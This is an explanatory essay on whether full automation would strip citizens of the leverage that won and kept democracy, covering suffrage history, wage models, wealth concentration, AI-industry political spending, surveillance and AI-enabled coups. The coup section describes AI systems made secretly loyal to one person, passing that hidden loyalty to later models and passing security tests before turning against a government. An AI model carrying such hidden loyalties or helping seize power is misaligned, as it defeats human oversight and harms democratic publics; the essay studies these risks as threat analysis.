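Losing a war may advance democracy more than needing soldiers to fight it. In 1918, Germany's army was collapsing and its units were in revolt. The old rulers gave way because they could no longer rely on soldiers to put down a revolution.

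### Elite rivalry, ideas and foreign pressure

Elites may also extend the vote for their own purposes. In 1867 the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli passed a wider reform than the one he had helped to defeat a year earlier, and some historians think he hoped grateful new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this. The reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and the party lost the next election. The Conservatives may have miscalculated, but unrest had also grown, including riots in Hyde Park in 1866.

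The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggest a different motive in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving favours to some of them. When millions can vote, politicians have more reason to promise things that everyone uses, such as sewers and clean water. Wealthy people who were missing out on favours, or who feared cholera, might therefore want a larger electorate. This motive could survive automation, because owners without friends in government would still suffer if politicians governed by handing out favours.

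In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasise the role of newly rich groups, who want protection from a state that can seize their property. They found that countries with high income inequality were more likely to democratise, while those with very unequal landholding were less likely to. Britain's new industrial rich gained a lot in 1832, when most workers gained nothing.

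Other researchers put more weight on ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Europeans were reading Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, while Germany and Sweden became democracies only around 1918. But new ideas may need enough educated people to spread them. Kurzman and Leahey's *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (2004) found that countries where more adults had a higher education made larger democratic gains in 1989–1996. It also found historical evidence that intellectuals were important in 1905–1912.

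Religion may have mattered too. The political scientist Samuel Huntington observed that about three-quarters of the countries that became democracies between 1974 and 1989 were Catholic. He thought this was partly because the Catholic Church had turned against dictatorship in the 1960s. Priests and professors can oppose a government whether or not the economy needs them, but a government that doesn't fear their followers may find it easier to ignore them.

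Foreign governments have sometimes imposed democracy, as the United States did in Japan after 1945. Even without an occupation, a country's neighbours seem to affect how democratic it is. Samuels and Thomson found that a region's level of democracy remained a strong predictor of the level in each of its countries. Democratic neighbours could therefore protect democracy for a while if automation reached countries at different times, but not if it weakened democracy in all of them at once.

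The economist Roger Congleton rejects the revolutionary account more broadly, arguing in *Perfecting Parliament* (2011) that most Western countries reached democracy through many small, peaceful bargains. Bargaining still requires both sides to have something to offer, so this process may not help people who have lost their leverage.

### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage roughly doubled the electorate, and it is hard to explain as a response to a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changing attitudes. British suffragettes used violence, including bombing railway stations and a house belonging to the politician David Lloyd George, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst said that Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised". But Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the suffragettes could have started a revolution.

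Women's work in the First World War doesn't explain women's suffrage well either. In 1918 Britain gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property qualification or were married to a man who did. Many of the women who had made shells in wartime factories were too young and had to wait until 1928. Neither a war nor a threat of revolution can explain why men in neutral Switzerland, who rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a 1959 referendum, approved it by about the same margin in 1971.

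In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced close elections and thought women would vote for them. This explanation requires competitive elections, but it doesn't require women to be able to threaten anyone.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory can explain why attitudes were enough in this case. Women are spread across rich and poor families, so letting them vote moved little money from rich to poor. People may therefore be able to win the vote without much leverage if those in power have little to lose. That would help citizens of an automated country only if the owners of the automation weren't afraid of how the majority would vote.

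### Keeping the vote

Even if citizens won the vote because they had leverage, pessimists still need to show that they would lose the vote if they lost that leverage. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites can't take the vote back, noting that people become relatively hard to exclude once political parties have formed. They drop that assumption in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. There, elites create democracy when repression would hurt them too much and nobody believes their promises of other concessions, but democracy lasts only if elites don't later have a strong incentive to overthrow it.

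Revolutionaries in Paris forced the French government to grant all men the vote in 1848. The army crushed a workers' uprising that June, and in 1850 a conservative parliament took the vote away from 2.8 million men. The economy still needed their work, but they were no longer an immediate threat.

Other concessions have outlasted the danger that prompted them. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Reforming to Survive* found that after the Russian Revolution, states facing a greater threat of revolution expanded their social policies more than others, and that some of these differences lasted for decades.

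Citizens of rich democracies have already lost some of the leverage that may have helped them win the vote. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither government then tried to take the vote from young men. Manufacturing's share of British jobs has fallen from roughly 30% in the early 1970s to less than 10% today, but British workers have kept the vote. In the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy, Evelyne Huber and John Stephens describe their influential account of how organised workers helped win democracy as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age".

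These examples are reassuring about what happens when people lose one kind of leverage at a time. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if people lost all of it, because governments that stopped needing conscripts still needed taxpayers, and nurses and train drivers can strike as miners once did.

The invented figures above can also describe a country that is already a democracy, if we ignore wages and assume that owners keep whatever output is left after the costs in the table. In the industrial economy, owners keep 85 under democracy and would keep 80 without it, so they have no reason to attempt a coup even if it is certain to succeed. In the automated economy, they keep 700 under democracy and would keep 982 without it, even after paying everyone an allowance. If they would lose everything in a failed coup, an attempt would be worthwhile only if they thought the chance of success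 was more than 71%.

Democracy could therefore survive long after owners stopped needing workers, provided coups remained risky. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament.

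## Who would own automated production?

The invented figures for an automated economy were based on two uncertain assumptions, that a small elite owned the machines and that nobody else's work mattered. Citizens would lose less leverage if many people owned the machines or if human work kept some of its value.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Work hasn't always been as valuable as it is now. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) points out that land was the scarce resource before the Industrial Revolution, and populations grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Technology and machinery then grew much faster than the population, so workers became the scarce resource and average wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Korinek sees no reason for this to last if companies can build machines that do everything people do.

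*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the change by dividing jobs into small tasks and ranking them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In the model, machines take over the tasks that need the least computing power first. Because production needs all the tasks, people who do what machines can't become more valuable as machines become more plentiful. But automation also pushes people into the tasks that remain. If too many people compete for too few tasks, their wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

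In this model, wages stay above that level only if:

*machines per worker > share of tasks automated ÷ share not automated*

Count one machine as enough equipment to do one person's work. When machines can do 90% of tasks, supporting wages requires more than nine machines per worker. At 99% it requires more than 99, and at 100% no number is enough. Wages therefore depend on whether companies build machines faster than they automate tasks. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

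| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A few more tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise steadily, while output grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, but the hardest only slowly | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

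With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to a little over a third of their earlier level. They could rise again if AI also sped up technological progress. Five years into a collapse, people might not know whether it came from a temporary burst of automation or a permanent change, or whether to fight for their jobs or for a share of the machines as a result.

### High wages without leverage

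Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do all work but computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. An employer would therefore still pay a person up to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo calculates that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages.

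That works only if the workers don't need anything else that is scarce. Restrepo accepts that a zone without AI would have to compete with the automated economy for resources such as land. He notes that wages and land income combined would still rise, but people who own no land would receive none of the land income. Machinery creates a similar problem. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn good wages at the start partly because they have plenty of machines to work with. After full automation, they would have to outbid everyone else who wanted those machines. This is the main reason the two models disagree about wages.

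They agree that people's work would make up a shrinking share of the economy. In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing while human brainpower doesn't. The estimates he cites suggest that the world's computers together can do about as many calculations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to grow 80,000 to 8 million times larger. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, and by then the labour share in his model could be at most half.

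Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. He expects machines to take over all bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and policing. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Workers could therefore earn more than they do today and still achieve nothing by striking.

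### Work that people want from people

Some customers might insist on human workers even if machines could do the job equally well. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. He supposes that people's satisfaction follows this formula:

*satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−machine goods) + (1 − e^−human services)*

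People in this example could live very well without any human services, yet they spend a larger share of their money on them as machine goods become more plentiful. If the supply of human services stays at one unit per person, that share is about 9% with one unit of machine goods, 52% with five, and 99% with ten. The share rises because extra machine goods become almost worthless to people who already have so many, so their price falls faster than their quantity rises.

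Trammell doubts that this will happen. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their extra money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. AI could keep inventing new products that people want, and many of them would compete with human performers for people's time. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national income. Trammell also cites research finding that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services, yet the US labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer, because companies keep finding new uses for machines.

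These examples are inconclusive because the new products also needed workers, and nobody has yet seen how people choose when machines can do everything. People still prefer watching human chess players to computers that could easily beat them.

Even if Trammell is too pessimistic, many of these jobs would give people little leverage. A singers' strike, for example, wouldn't stop the power stations. Korinek and Suh also list judges and lawmakers among the workers society might choose not to replace, and they could have much more leverage. A judge can obstruct a ruler by refusing to approve an unlawful arrest, however small the labour share is.

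### Physical limits and slow adoption

Whether physical limits protect workers depends on what is scarce. If robots can't fit pipes, plumbers can bargain for high wages. If minerals are scarce, both machines and workers become less useful. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which a tenth of income went to the owners of a scarce resource. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though some tasks were never automated.

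Slow adoption would help workers more, because it would give companies time to build more machines per worker. Korinek and Suh find that deliberately slowing automation could raise wages a lot, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output. Empiricrafting, an economics newsletter, suggests that work limited by social or physical constraints will probably keep labour's share of income above zero for centuries, but a share slightly above zero wouldn't give most people much leverage. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date just after 2100 for machines that could do all human work, but AI models have improved greatly since then.

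### Meade's butlers

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would lead to what he called a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few extremely rich property owners would receive most of the income. Automated industries would need few workers, so wages would be low and many people would work as the owners' butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

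Meade's scenario shows why demand for human service might not protect democracy. An employer who insists on a human butler won't replace him with a machine, but can easily replace him with another person. Butlers might also vote as their employers wished, which was the old argument for property qualifications for voting.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revives this worry. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered its return and raised the wages of the people who used it. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. The same process may help explain why the crisis that Marx predicted,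 which Goldstein and Salib compare with today's fears, never came. It would stop under full automation, because capital could then produce goods without workers.

### How a gap in saving becomes a gap in ownership

Suppose a group of owners holds 70% of a country's wealth and everyone else holds 30%. Nobody earns wages, and everyone earns 15% a year on their wealth. The owners save 60% of that income, so their wealth grows by 9% a year. The rest need most of their income to live on and save only 10% of it, so their wealth grows by 1.5% a year.

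| Year | Owners' wealth | Everyone else's wealth | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 166 | 35 | 83% |
| 20 | 392 | 40 | 91% |
| 30 | 929 | 47 | 95% |

Everyone is richer after 30 years, and nobody has taken anything from anyone else. But most people together now own only a twentieth of the country's wealth.

The size of the effect depends on the rates of return and saving. If everyone earned 5% instead of 15%, the owners' share would reach 83% after 30 years. If everyone also saved the same share of their income, the owners' share would stay at 70%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses this possibility, in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return and the distribution of wealth stops changing. Trammell and Patel think the rich would earn more, because they can invest in fast-growing private companies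 that small investors can't. If the owners earned 17% and everyone else earned 13%, and both saved half their income, the owners' share would reach 80%.

Redistribution could stop the drift, but the amount needed would depend on how much of the money recipients saved. In the first example, a government could hold the owners' share at 70% by transferring about 2.3% of their wealth to everyone else each year, if the owners paid out of their savings and the recipients kept it all invested. If the recipients saved only a tenth of it, the government would have to transfer about 6% a year.

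### The critics of Trammell and Patel

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that they conflate several issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear matters a lot for AI, since Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. A chip would therefore have to bring in about 45% of its price each year for its owner to make 15%, which may be hard if many rivals own the same chips.

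The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it implausible that AI could take over everything while property law stayed the same. He also points out that people found new work when machines replaced most farm workers. Under full automation, though, there would be no new jobs to move into. His point about property law is stronger, because thirty years is a long time to go without a revolution, a war or a government that taxes fortunes. But the people who lost their property might not be the rich. A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team commented on the essay that AI systems might end up owning most capital, because they would understand new investments better than people.

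Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than about equality. They argue that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause destruction, and that a society could find ways to keep the power to destroy widely shared. The same commenter replied that a government would see a dangerous population as a threat to reduce. Duvenaud similarly expects disruptive citizens to provoke a crackdown.

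### Who owns AI in late 2026

Companies own most of the computing power behind AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the AI supercomputing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

Shares in some of these companies have made their staff very rich. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). At the end of the first day of trading, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, about the same as the combined net worth of the poorest third of American households ($432 billion across about 45 million families). The comparison is less remarkable than it sounds, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they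 own. The shares also fell 8.5% the next day. Their price reflects hopes of future profit, and much of their value could disappear if a rival built something better.

Wealth as a whole changes more slowly. Herbst reports that the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of the country's wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's figures began in 1989. The poorer half held 2.3%.

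Ownership of company shares is much more concentrated than that. Trammell and Patel give these figures for publicly traded shares held by American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The richest tenth therefore already held 93%, almost the share the owners reach after 30 years in the saving example. Most families' main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation. They estimate that if income came only from capital, and everyone had the same saving rate and the same return on capital, the Gini index for income might settle at around 95. The highest on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

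### What could spread the gains

Competition could stop AI companies from keeping most of the profits. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) describes two possible markets. In one, many small companies compete using open models. In the other, a few companies use their lead to buy or absorb their rivals and take most of the profit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the competitive market more likely, because a company can't charge much for its AI if customers can get something nearly as good for the cost of running it.

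The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the benefits of their inventions, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. Trammell and Patel likewise note that railways enriched the people who used them to trade goods more than the people who owned them. Competition among AI companies would also make people better off as customers, but it would not make them owners, and the rents might simply move to the owners of chips, electricity and land.

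Pension funds give many workers a share in companies, and once a company such as Anthropic goes public, ordinary funds can buy its shares. This partly answers Trammell and Patel's worry about private markets, although early investors have usually made large gains by then. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time they wrote, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

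Pensions also depend on work, because people build them up by saving part of their wages. Under full automation, the young would have nothing to save unless they inherited something or received it from the government. Pensions also give savers little control over the companies they invest in, since fund managers usually cast the votes that come with the shares and few savers know how their managers voted.

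### When inequality stops buying growth

In *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) argues that voters would refuse to accept this much inequality. Voters in rich democracies dislike inequality, frmsaul argues, but tolerate it because they believe it brings growth. Governments make it easier to accept by giving people a stake, through retirement accounts invested in shares and help with buying homes. Once superintelligent AI did all the work and chose all the investments, inequality would no longer produce growth, and voters would turn against it. frmsaul concludes that a country could then have only two of inequality, democracy and superintelligence.

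Voters already seem to resent the AI boom. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling in which AI mattered more to American voters than guns, climate change or abortion. In November 2026, ten states had 41 measures about data centres on the ballot, and with most results in by the next day, the industry had won only one, according to Herbst. But people could also object to the noise, water use and electricity bills of data centres, so these votes are weak evidence of how they feel about inequality in general.

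The claim that inequality would stop producing growth is doubtful. Full automation would remove one way inequality encourages growth, since nobody would need large rewards to work hard or start companies. But growth would still require somebody to save. In the saving example, total wealth grows almost tenfold in 30 years because the owners save so much. If a government had divided the wealth equally at the start and everyone had saved 10%, total wealth would have grown by only 56%. A government could avoid this slower growth by investing on the public's behalf, but voters would have to let it reinvest money they could have spent.

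Voters might still reject inequality, because the growth would go to somebody else. Suppose the non-owners are 90% of the population. After 30 years they would have 47 under the unequal system, but 141 if the government divided the wealth equally, even though growth would be slower. Owners could argue only that their investments made goods cheaper and better for everyone.

Taxing the owners could be harder than outvoting them. Dorrell cites a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, who found that a 15% tax on capital income in the UK would reduce total household income by more than twice what it raised. Owners could also invest in countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earned 5% a year, an owner who put all new investment into a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. If capital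 earned 100% a year, this would take no more than a year.

The owners of automated production would also have a say in which of frmsaul's three things to give up. Voters might prefer to give up inequality, but the owners would have a strong reason to give up democracy instead.

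## Could control of automated production become political rule?

Owners of automated production who wanted to end democracy would need a way to do it. John D. Rockefeller was the richest man in the United States in 1911, but he had to comply when the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of his company, Standard Oil. The East India Company, by contrast, turned commercial power into political rule. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it governed much of India with a private army of about 200,000 men. Many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the next year.

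Rockefeller had money but no army, so he could only try to influence the officials who made and enforced the law. An owner who controlled enough armed machines might be able to ignore those officials. Either kind of owner would also want to know who was likely to resist, and AI is already making that easier to find out.

### Buying influence

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress before the November 2026 elections. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national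 law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

Both networks gained little from their spending in the closest races, where most of the Republicans they backed lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also spent over $8.1 million in a New York Democratic primary to oppose Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

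The Republicans might have lost anyway, and campaign money may be a poor way to change votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

In *Election results*, White tracks AI and cryptocurrency money together. Her election-night figures showed that these donors had got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. A group can achieve a record like that by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Such spending doesn't change who wins, but it may make the winners more willing to take a donor's calls.

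Lobbying gets much less attention. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta reported more than $24 million. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, but often lose once voters pay attention. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a possible example. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can receive reports or punish anyone for breaking it.

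Favourable rules give owners much less than political rule, but they might be able to rule without governing openly. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could change society, described one possibility to 80,000 Hours. Elections would continue, and the candidate who offered the best material benefits would win. People would accept this because they were getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe.

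This scenario depends on voters not caring much about the decisions the oligarchs make. American voters in 2026 cared enough about data centres to reject nearly every ballot measure that would have helped the industry. But few of those voters had become rich because of AI, and people who lived comfortably on its profits might object less.

### Watching the opposition

The best evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether local governments bought facial recognition systems in response to unrest, and whether the systems worked. They combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to use with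 it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because places that expect unrest buy more cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how protests changed with the weather, which officials can't control. People protest less in heavy rain, for example. When the weather was good for protesting, protests rose less in areas that had bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had bought little. The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract. Some of that software was for commercial customers, so government spending on repression helped fund commercial innovation.

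Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effect on unrest directly. Areas with more cameras might also have stricter censorship, so fewer of their protests would reach the news. Cameras that deter a local protest about unpaid wages may also not stop a national one. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite one of the world's largest surveillance systems, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

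Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, even though many people expect it to make repression cheaper and more precise. One such weakness, identified by the political scientist Eddie Yang, is that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so a repressive government has less honest data for training its AI. Using data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that the AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and least accurate in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they really thought.

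Surveillance also helps whoever commands the police, which is usually the state rather than the company that makes the cameras. Chinese technology companies have become rich by selling to the state without gaining power over it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, one of China's richest people, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. The authorities then stopped his company, Ant Group, from selling shares, days before what would have been the largest stock market launch in history.

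### Forces that cannot refuse an order

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that an emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by persuading them. Later rulers have also depended on people they had to persuade. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power, water and trains. Kapp fled within five days.

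*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president might insist that military robots put the president's commands above the law. If the robots had replaced most soldiers, too few people would be left to refuse an illegal order. AI could also replace strikers and civil servants, so the refusals that defeated the Kapp Putsch would achieve nothing. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

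AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could have its systems train the next generation to obey him while appearing to serve the public. Those systems might then help design later ones and pass the loyalty on. An army could buy robots that passed every security test but turned against the government on the day of a coup. Human spies also hide their loyalties, but each has to be recruited separately, whereas a few compromised systems could pass their loyalty on to a whole AI workforce.

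The last is exclusive access. If a few officials or executives had a much better AI than everyone else, they could use its help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons to gradually gain enough power to stage a coup.

Loyal AI could threaten democracy by replacing civil servants, even without robot soldiers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained American presidents even as their power grew, and that AI removes those constraints. A president appoints about 4,000 people to run a civilian workforce of roughly two million and can't check what they all do, but he could if AI did their work. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton". They also think that if democracies support open access to the best models,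 AI agents could defend citizens by detecting manipulation and helping people organise against companies or governments that go too far.

Dictators would gain even more from obedient officials. A talented general can win a war but also lead a coup, so dictators often promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises his article with the security expert Bruce Schneier on how AI might solve this problem by watching officials or replacing them. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will run half of federal government operations within two years.

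People can still obstruct rulers who use AI. A Chinese system called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for corruption and favouritism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky also expects rulers to become dependent on the engineers who run their AI, because they could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler noticing. He calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who installed and overthrew emperors.

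This would help only while AI systems needed engineers. Gunitsky thinks they will for the foreseeable future, but under full automation the praetorians would be machines too. Even before then, a small group of engineers might be a weaker check than a large army and civil service, because someone like Kapp would find it much easier to win over only fifty people.

### How likely is rule by a handful of people?

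*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, a dictatorship overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%.

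These numbers are nonplus's own judgements, which combine gut estimates with a simple model that also takes gut estimates as inputs, and the ranges are wide. They apply only to futures in which superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers then had a 50% chance of solving alignment, would multiply 23% by 0.4 and get about 9%, before adding any risk from other futures.

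Someone who accepts the 23% estimate should think the risk to democracy is higher, under the same assumptions, because democracy could end without a single group of at most 25 people taking charge of the world. A ruling party with a thousand senior members, or a few hundred rich families, could abolish elections. Several dictatorships could also divide the world between them, leaving no democracies.

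The 8% is low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. Governments clearly have the means to do so today. Gunitsky reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. AI companies are also still small compared with the world economy. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

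It is less certain that the government would see the danger in time. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed. The leading company might then have systems that nobody else could defend against, and might keep the best of them for its own use. If it sold them to the army and police instead, the government would depend on the company it was supposed to control.

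Competition among companies is a safeguard for now, but it would be weakest during the rapid progress that makes a takeover plausible. Governments could try to keep several companies evenly matched. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe.

A government that stopped a company from taking power might also keep the company's technology. A reader of Cotra's essay thinks it much more likely that the government will nationalise AI companies, fully or partly, and that the executive will gain great control over the models' values. In Carvalho's worst case, the leading AI companies become partners of the security services. It would then make little difference which had captured the other, the state or the companies' owners. The strength of government is therefore a good reason to think takeovers by companies alone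 are unlikely, but it doesn't make a takeover by the government less likely.

Courts have sometimes stopped a president from taking private property. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them at once. The Court had no way to force him, so it relied on his willingness to obey and on officials and soldiers who might have refused to help him defy the ruling. If AI systems that obeyed only the president replaced those people, a court could rely only on his willingness to obey.

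### Would democracies keep up?

Even if no one inside a democracy seized power, a dictatorship might overtake it. Until now, democracy seems to have been good for growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. Countries often become democracies just after a recession, which could make any recovery look like an effect of democracy. To account for this, they compared countries whose incomes had been following similar paths. They got similar results for countries that became democracies as part of a regional wave.

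The gain took about 25 years, which works out to roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu and his co-authors found signs that the gain came from more investment, more schooling, better health, economic reforms and less unrest.

Full automation would affect these causes of democracy's advantage differently. Education and health would still benefit citizens but would no longer raise output. Dictators could suppress unrest more cheaply. Democracies might still attract more investment, because investors would prefer a country whose ruler couldn't seize their machines. But a dictator who already owned the machines could reinvest the profits without needing outside investors. Democracies could therefore lose most of their advantage, though that alone wouldn't put them behind dictatorships.

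Democracies would fall behind if voters chose slower growth, for example by rejecting more data centres. The Chinese government doesn't need voters' approval to build them. Voters may have good reasons to say no, and companies can build elsewhere. But small differences in growth could matter far more in an automated economy. If a dictatorship grew at 20% a year and a democracy of the same size grew at 15%, the dictatorship's economy would be nearly three times as large after 25 years.

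Smaller countries usually keep their independence. Luxembourg has survived beside Germany, and nuclear weapons have let much poorer states deter richer ones. The danger would be greater if a lead in AI could overcome those weapons, or if smaller democracies had to rent their AI from a dictatorship. At present, dictatorships are more often the ones renting. OpenAI and Oracle will run the giant data centre central to the UAE's plans, according to Gunitsky. The monarchy's AI will therefore depend partly on decisions in Washington.

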